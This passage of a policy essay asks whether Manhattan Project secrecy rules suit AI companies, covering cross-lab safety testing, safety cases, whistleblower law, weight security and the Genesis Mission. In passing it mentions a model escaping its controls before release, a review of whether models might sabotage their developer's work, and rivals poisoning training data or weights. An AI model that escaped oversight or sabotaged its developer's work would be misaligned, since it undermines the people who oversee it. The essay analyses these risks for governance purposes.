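Rival companies have the skill to test each other's models and a motive to look hard for faults. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each relaxed some of their external safeguards so the other could run safety tests, and they published the results in August. Anthropic found OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 too willing to help with harmful requests, while OpenAI found that Anthropic's models often declined to answer factual questions when unsure.

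The exchange brought in testers who did not share the developer's assumptions, at little risk to its secrets. Neither company had to hand over its weights or training methods, so neither could learn much about why the other's models behaved as they did. Both tested models that customers could already use. Testing before release would give the developer more time to act on the results, but it would reveal the model's abilities to a competitor.

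The Frontier Model Forum offers a more regular channel. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded this industry body in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 it announced an agreement under which members share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. A private channel suits findings that are too dangerous to publish but that other developers need. But the full agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot tell how much members share or what happens to members that share nothing. Governments and independent researchers may never hear the warnings that companies share through the Forum.

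Competition law makes companies more hesitant to talk to each other. On 18 September 2026, according to the Associated Press, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

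The suit concerns an alleged agreement to slow down, which is very different from telling a rival about a flaw. An agreement to delay products can deprive customers of something they would have bought, whereas a warning about a flaw usually makes products safer. But a discussion of risks can easily turn to release dates, so a cautious lawyer may prefer that nobody attend. Most of the antitrust experts in a November 2026 collection by the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance that listed permitted subjects would probably be enough for exchanges about flaws and failed safeguards, but it would be less useful to companies that wanted to coordinate a pause.

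### Safety cases

A company can also improve its checks from within. In November 2026, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had introduced safety cases, which are evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

A safety case helps overcome barriers between teams because whoever writes it has to state what the argument depends on. If the case relies on the model's written reasoning, a reviewer can ask how the company trained that reasoning and demand the training records. It also matters that the review happens before staff use the model, since a model can cause harm inside the company, or escape its controls, long before any customer sees it.

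The reviewers must be able to enter every relevant compartment, though, or they will approve arguments without being able to check the weakest premise. They also need the authority to stop a model. Employees who review a launch that their managers badly want are in a harder position than the directors of Los Alamos and Livermore, who ask for independent assessments of their own weapons. An outside reviewer can reduce the pressure on those employees. In 2025 Anthropic had both an internal team and METR review a report on whether its models might sabotage its work, and published both reviews with the report.

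### Whistleblower protection

When these channels fail, an employee may have to take a warning outside the company. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind argued in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate. Those laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the acts that create AI risks were not yet illegal.

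California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026, partly fills that gap. It protects employees who report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety posed by a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no other law. They may report it to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities or to certain people within the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

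The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who discovers a danger while doing other work may have to rely on more general laws. "Catastrophic" means, roughly, more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. The breach of the Medicare portal would almost certainly not have met that threshold.

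European law covers more people, including contractors and former employees as well as current staff. Since August 2026, the European Union's whistleblower directive has expressly protected those who report breaches of the AI Act. They can report directly to an authority and, under certain conditions, to the public. But the directive protects reports of breaches of the law, so it may not protect someone who reports a danger that the AI Act does not address.

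The Information reports that OpenAI and Anthropic lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that the laws could expose trade secrets, although both have since published or updated their own whistleblowing policies. The objection has some force for disclosures to the press, but much less for confidential reports to a regulator, who can examine a trade secret without publishing it.

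Compartments limit what any of these laws can achieve. An employee who sees only one part of a project may notice something odd but lack the reasonable grounds the law requires, and asking colleagues in another compartment could itself break the access rules. Disputes over those rules can become bitter, as with the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026. SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models used internally, normally every three months. Officials can then ask questions without waiting for an employee to risk their career, but only about dangers that the company has assessed and chosen to include.

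## How far the atomic bomb project is a guide to AI

American officials often compare AI to the Manhattan Project. Chris Wright, the energy secretary, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025 (Gibbons, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, 2026). Most such comparisons are about urgency and money, but Aschenbrenner also drew a conclusion about secrecy. In *lock down the labs*, a chapter of his 2024 essay, he predicted that AI secrets would soon deserve as much protection as the blueprints of the B-21 bomber.

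The argument that AI companies should adopt something like Groves's rules on compartments depends on claims about both the bomb project and AI. It assumes that the bomb project had a secret core and that guarding it gave the United States a valuable lead. It also assumes that AI has a core that companies can guard, that a lead in AI would last long enough to matter, and that the people and aims are similar enough for the same rules to work. Soviet spying casts doubt on how well the bomb project guarded its core, but even if it had guarded it perfectly, the claims about AI could still be wrong.

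### The secret core

After the war, officials disagreed about what the secret of the bomb was. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, an essay on what atomic spying can teach AI companies, quotes the historian Michael Gordin on why Groves let so much information out despite his care about security. Groves cared most about protecting advanced technical details, while his opponents thought even a general outline would save a rival time. Hans Bethe believed, according to FAS, that the basic idea of the atomic bomb involved no secrets, but he said of the hydrogen bomb that "this time we have a real secret to protect".

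In 1979 the journalist Howard Morland worked out that secret without a security clearance and with little training in physics. According to Wilson, Morland interviewed weapons scientists and read encyclopaedia articles, one of them by Teller. His drawings were accurate enough that the government sued to stop a magazine from printing them, and the lawsuit suggested to everyone that he was right. The government later dropped the case. Secrecy had kept the design from the public for 28 years, but the Soviet Union had tested a similar bomb by 1955.

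Model weights are a more clearly defined central secret than any the bomb project had. A spy with a bomb design still needed plants to make the fissile material, whereas a thief with the weights needs only enough chips to run the model. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) argues that protecting weights from foreign adversaries would take an unprecedented level of security. But a company can guard its weights without restricting discussion among its researchers, so the need to protect weights is a weak argument for compartmentalising research.

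In AI, compartmentalisation mainly protects methods. A company that launches a product shows its rivals roughly what is possible, but it can still hide the exact settings, the training data and the failed attempts. Need-to-know rules still protect something valuable if Groves was right that the details are worth most, but if his opponents were right, the launch has already revealed what saves rivals the most time.

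### How long a lead lasts

The American monopoly on the bomb lasted 49 months. AI companies usually have much shorter leads, partly because there are more of them. Suppose each rival has a 5% chance (an invented figure) of independently discovering a company's secret method in any given month. A single rival would take 20 months on average to find it. With five rivals, the first would find it in four or five months on average, though the company would stay ahead of the other four for a while.

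A short lead could still matter if progress became much faster. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) considers what would happen if AI systems did all AI research themselves. It says that even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of development into a year. A six-month lead would then equal five years of progress at the old pace.

Delays would come to matter just as much. Compartments that slowed this faster research by a tenth would lose as much progress each year as research used to make in a year. They might slow it less if AI agents did most of the work, because fewer people would need to know each method. But the agents would then have access to the methods, and the company would have to decide what each agent could read.

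### People, plants and products

Even if AI has secrets worth guarding, Groves's rules might work differently in AI companies.

| | Bomb project | AI companies | Effect on internal barriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation | One state project | Several competitors | More useful to a company, less to its country |
| Staff | Bound by war and isolation | Free to join a rival | More useful, but for a shorter time |
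| What a rival lacks | Scarce material and vast plants | Chips, and files or ideas that people can copy | More useful |
| Use | Hidden weapon | Products on public sale | Less useful |
| Goal | A working bomb | Open-ended research | Less useful, because they cost more |

If an engineer takes a method from one San Francisco company to another, the first company loses an advantage but the United States still has the method. Compartmentalisation can therefore benefit a company much more than the country. Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* calls the bomb project and AI development "polar opposites" because the government started and oversaw the bomb project and understood the science. Groves could order two sites to share a result. No official has that authority over OpenAI and Google, so barriers between companies can remain even when the companies and the public would gain from an exchange.

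Condon understood that residents of Los Alamos had to stay until six months after the war, whereas AI researchers can leave whenever they like. If twenty people know a method and each has a 10% chance of moving to a rival in a given year, the chance that at least one moves that year is 88%. If only five people know it, the chance is 41% in one year and 79% over three years. Not everyone who leaves will reveal the method, but even without spies, small compartments probably only delay its spread.

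The atomic bomb project and AI research have both relied on foreign scientists. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a large share of the top researchers in an American AI project would have to be Chinese nationals. Many of the foreign scientists on the bomb project had fled the enemy, whereas a Chinese researcher may have relatives at home whom the Chinese government can threaten. This risk strengthens the case for limiting what any one person knows, but a company that treated all its Chinese staff as suspects would lose people it needs.

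Scarce material protected the American lead even after the government published Smyth's account of the project, because knowledge alone did not produce uranium-235. Wilson notes that Oppenheimer wanted post-war controls to focus more on materials than on documents. Chips are the closest equivalent in AI, and Hendrycks and colleagues compare them to uranium. But a rival short of chips gains a great deal from methods that reduce the computing power it needs, so a chip shortage makes those methods more important to guard.

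Gibbons quotes two experts who see nothing in the nuclear world like the public release of a powerful, general-purpose AI model. The bomb project's most valuable secret was its existence, whereas an AI company advertises its products. Compartments cannot hide what customers can try for themselves, or stop a rival from training its own model on a product's answers. Public use makes up for some of the criticism that compartments prevent, since millions of users will find faults the developers missed. But users can't see how the company trained the model, so they are much better at noticing faults than at explaining them.

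Groves's rule depended on someone knowing what each job required. That is possible when building a data centre, as it was when building K-25. It is much harder in research on new kinds of models, where nobody knows which result will matter. The bomb project also had an end in sight, whereas an AI company might keep its barriers for decades, long enough for the slow losses that worried Tolman's committee to build up.

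### Proposals for a government project

The best-known proposal came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Its November 2024 report made 32 recommendations, according to MeriTalk, and the first was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI that matches or surpasses people at every kind of mental task. Snider (2024), in *The New Cold War*, describes the idea as a public-private partnership, which is rather different from a secret Army laboratory.

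Others would give the government more control. CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* proposes that the Army secure the sites where scientists work, as it did for the bomb. In early 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman said it might be better if AGI were a government project, but that nationalisation did not seem very likely (SoylentNews, relaying a Fortune report). Around the same time, the Pentagon threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to accept government contracts. That November, Ackerman (2026) called for outright nationalisation in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* because he thought the companies' owners too dangerous to leave in charge.

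A merged project could remove both the barriers between companies and their duplicated work. But it would probably require security clearances and classify research, so researchers who can now publish or change employers might lose both freedoms. It could also silence objections. Eric Ross argues in Common Dreams that wartime secrecy suppressed atomic scientists' dissent, and that the bomb project continued after the threat of a German bomb had largely faded.

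The National Interest's *China Is Winning the AI Race With America's Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025) attributes the bomb project's success to talent and steady research funding, and argues that China is now applying that lesson better than the United States. If that explanation of the project's success is right, a government could copy what worked without copying the secrecy.

### The Genesis Mission

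The government's own programme, the Genesis Mission, is much more open than the bomb project was. President Donald Trump created it by executive order in November 2025. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". But the programme is meant to apply AI to scientific problems such as fusion energy and critical materials, whereas the Commission wanted a race to AGI. The Energy Department runs the programme and hopes to double scientific productivity within a decade, according to Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026).

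Darío Gil, who leads the programme, described his approach in February 2026 as "everybody's invited, everybody can participate" (Broadband Breakfast, *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery*, 2026). In July the department announced 278 awards to teams from 342 institutions. It also demonstrated a shared platform that any partner, including private companies, can enter with a single sign-on (FedScoop, *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform*). Japan has joined as the first foreign partner and is reportedly contributing $500 million (CoinGeek, *US taps Japan for $1B AI supremacy mission*).

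Some of the work is still closed. According to *The Genesis Mission* (Jamison, 2026), the executive order requires strict vetting of users and compliance with classification rules, and the National Nuclear Security Administration handles classified AI development. The arrangement is a little like wartime Los Alamos, with checks at the entrance and wide sharing inside, but it covers far more people. If each of the 342 institutions had ten users, and each user had the 0.2% chance of leaking assumed earlier, the chance of at least one leak would be 99.9%. The department should therefore assume that anything all users can see will eventually leak.

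The comparison with the Manhattan Project also exaggerates the Genesis Mission's budget. By late November 2026, about 15 agencies had committed more than $5 billion and companies another $2.5 billion, partly in computing time and access to models, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. Hendrycks and colleagues put the cost of the Manhattan Project at 0.4% of American GDP. The same share of today's GDP of roughly $30 trillion would be about $120 billion, sixteen times the Genesis commitments. Both chambers of Congress rejected a $1.2 billion budget request for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office. A Senate draft would allow up to about $468 million for Genesis work, but Congress has yet to pass the 2027 budget.

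### A project that rivals can see

Hendrycks and colleagues object to the Commission's plan because they think a crash programme to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything, would be impossible to hide. They imagine researchers and chips gathered in a desert compound that satellites could easily observe. They argue that China would try to stop the project rather than wait for the United States to gain a permanent advantage or lose control of its AI.

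China could begin by spying on the project. Then hackers or insiders could secretly tamper with the training data or the weights so that the finished model performed badly. If that failed, China could openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply or, in an extreme case, fire missiles at it. Burying the data centre would make construction take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and insiders and hackers could still get in. Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of such attacks already deters states from trying to dominate AI, much as the threat of retaliation deters nuclear war. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction".

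The argument about visibility is strong. Oak Ridge was enormous, but Germany had no satellites and most of the workers did not know what they were making. A huge AI data centre can hardly hide its general purpose. However, the desert compound goes well beyond the partnership that Snider described. Satellite images also can't show whether a data centre is training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions, so a rival might attack the wrong site or miss the right one.

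Compartments would have some use in an AI project, because an insider who can reach only one part of a training system can sabotage less of it. Keeping a rival ignorant of the project's progress is riskier, since the rival may assume the worst. Windows on Theory's *Reflections on "Making the Atomic Bomb"* notes that inflated estimates of Soviet abilities helped advocates of a US hydrogen bomb. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want tight security for model weights but more openness between rival states, possibly including inspections. *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) reports that President Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, were due to meet in Shenzhen in November 2026 and continue their discussions about AI.

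### What historians make of the analogy

The historian Adam Tooze rejects the comparison in Caixin's *不，人工智能竞赛不是当代的"曼哈顿计划"* (2026). He thinks officials invoke Los Alamos because it sounds both urgent and reassuring, and that the comparison sanitises the present danger. He considers it new that a technology with such large geopolitical effects came from private companies following the commercial logic behind search engines and advertising. This weakens the case for copying Groves's rules, which assumed a single employer with no products to sell.

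Wellerstein, who has written the fullest history of American nuclear secrecy, is more open to drawing lessons from it. In *The legacy of nuclear secrecy in the United States*, a 2019 talk, he suggested that this history could help in thinking about information controls on other technologies that might threaten human survival. But according to Rindzevičiūtė and colleagues, he also argues that there is no ready-made "nuclear" system of secrecy, because the aims of secrecy and the institutions that enforce it change with circumstances. In the same discussion, the historian Michael Falcone observes that the United States had almost no framework for secrecy before the 1940s and improvised one.

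Groves often made rules to solve particular problems. A written list of what two teams can share, like the one for Chicago and Los Alamos, could help an AI company whose teams need each other's results. His ban on discussing production schedules at Los Alamos would be a poor rule to copy.
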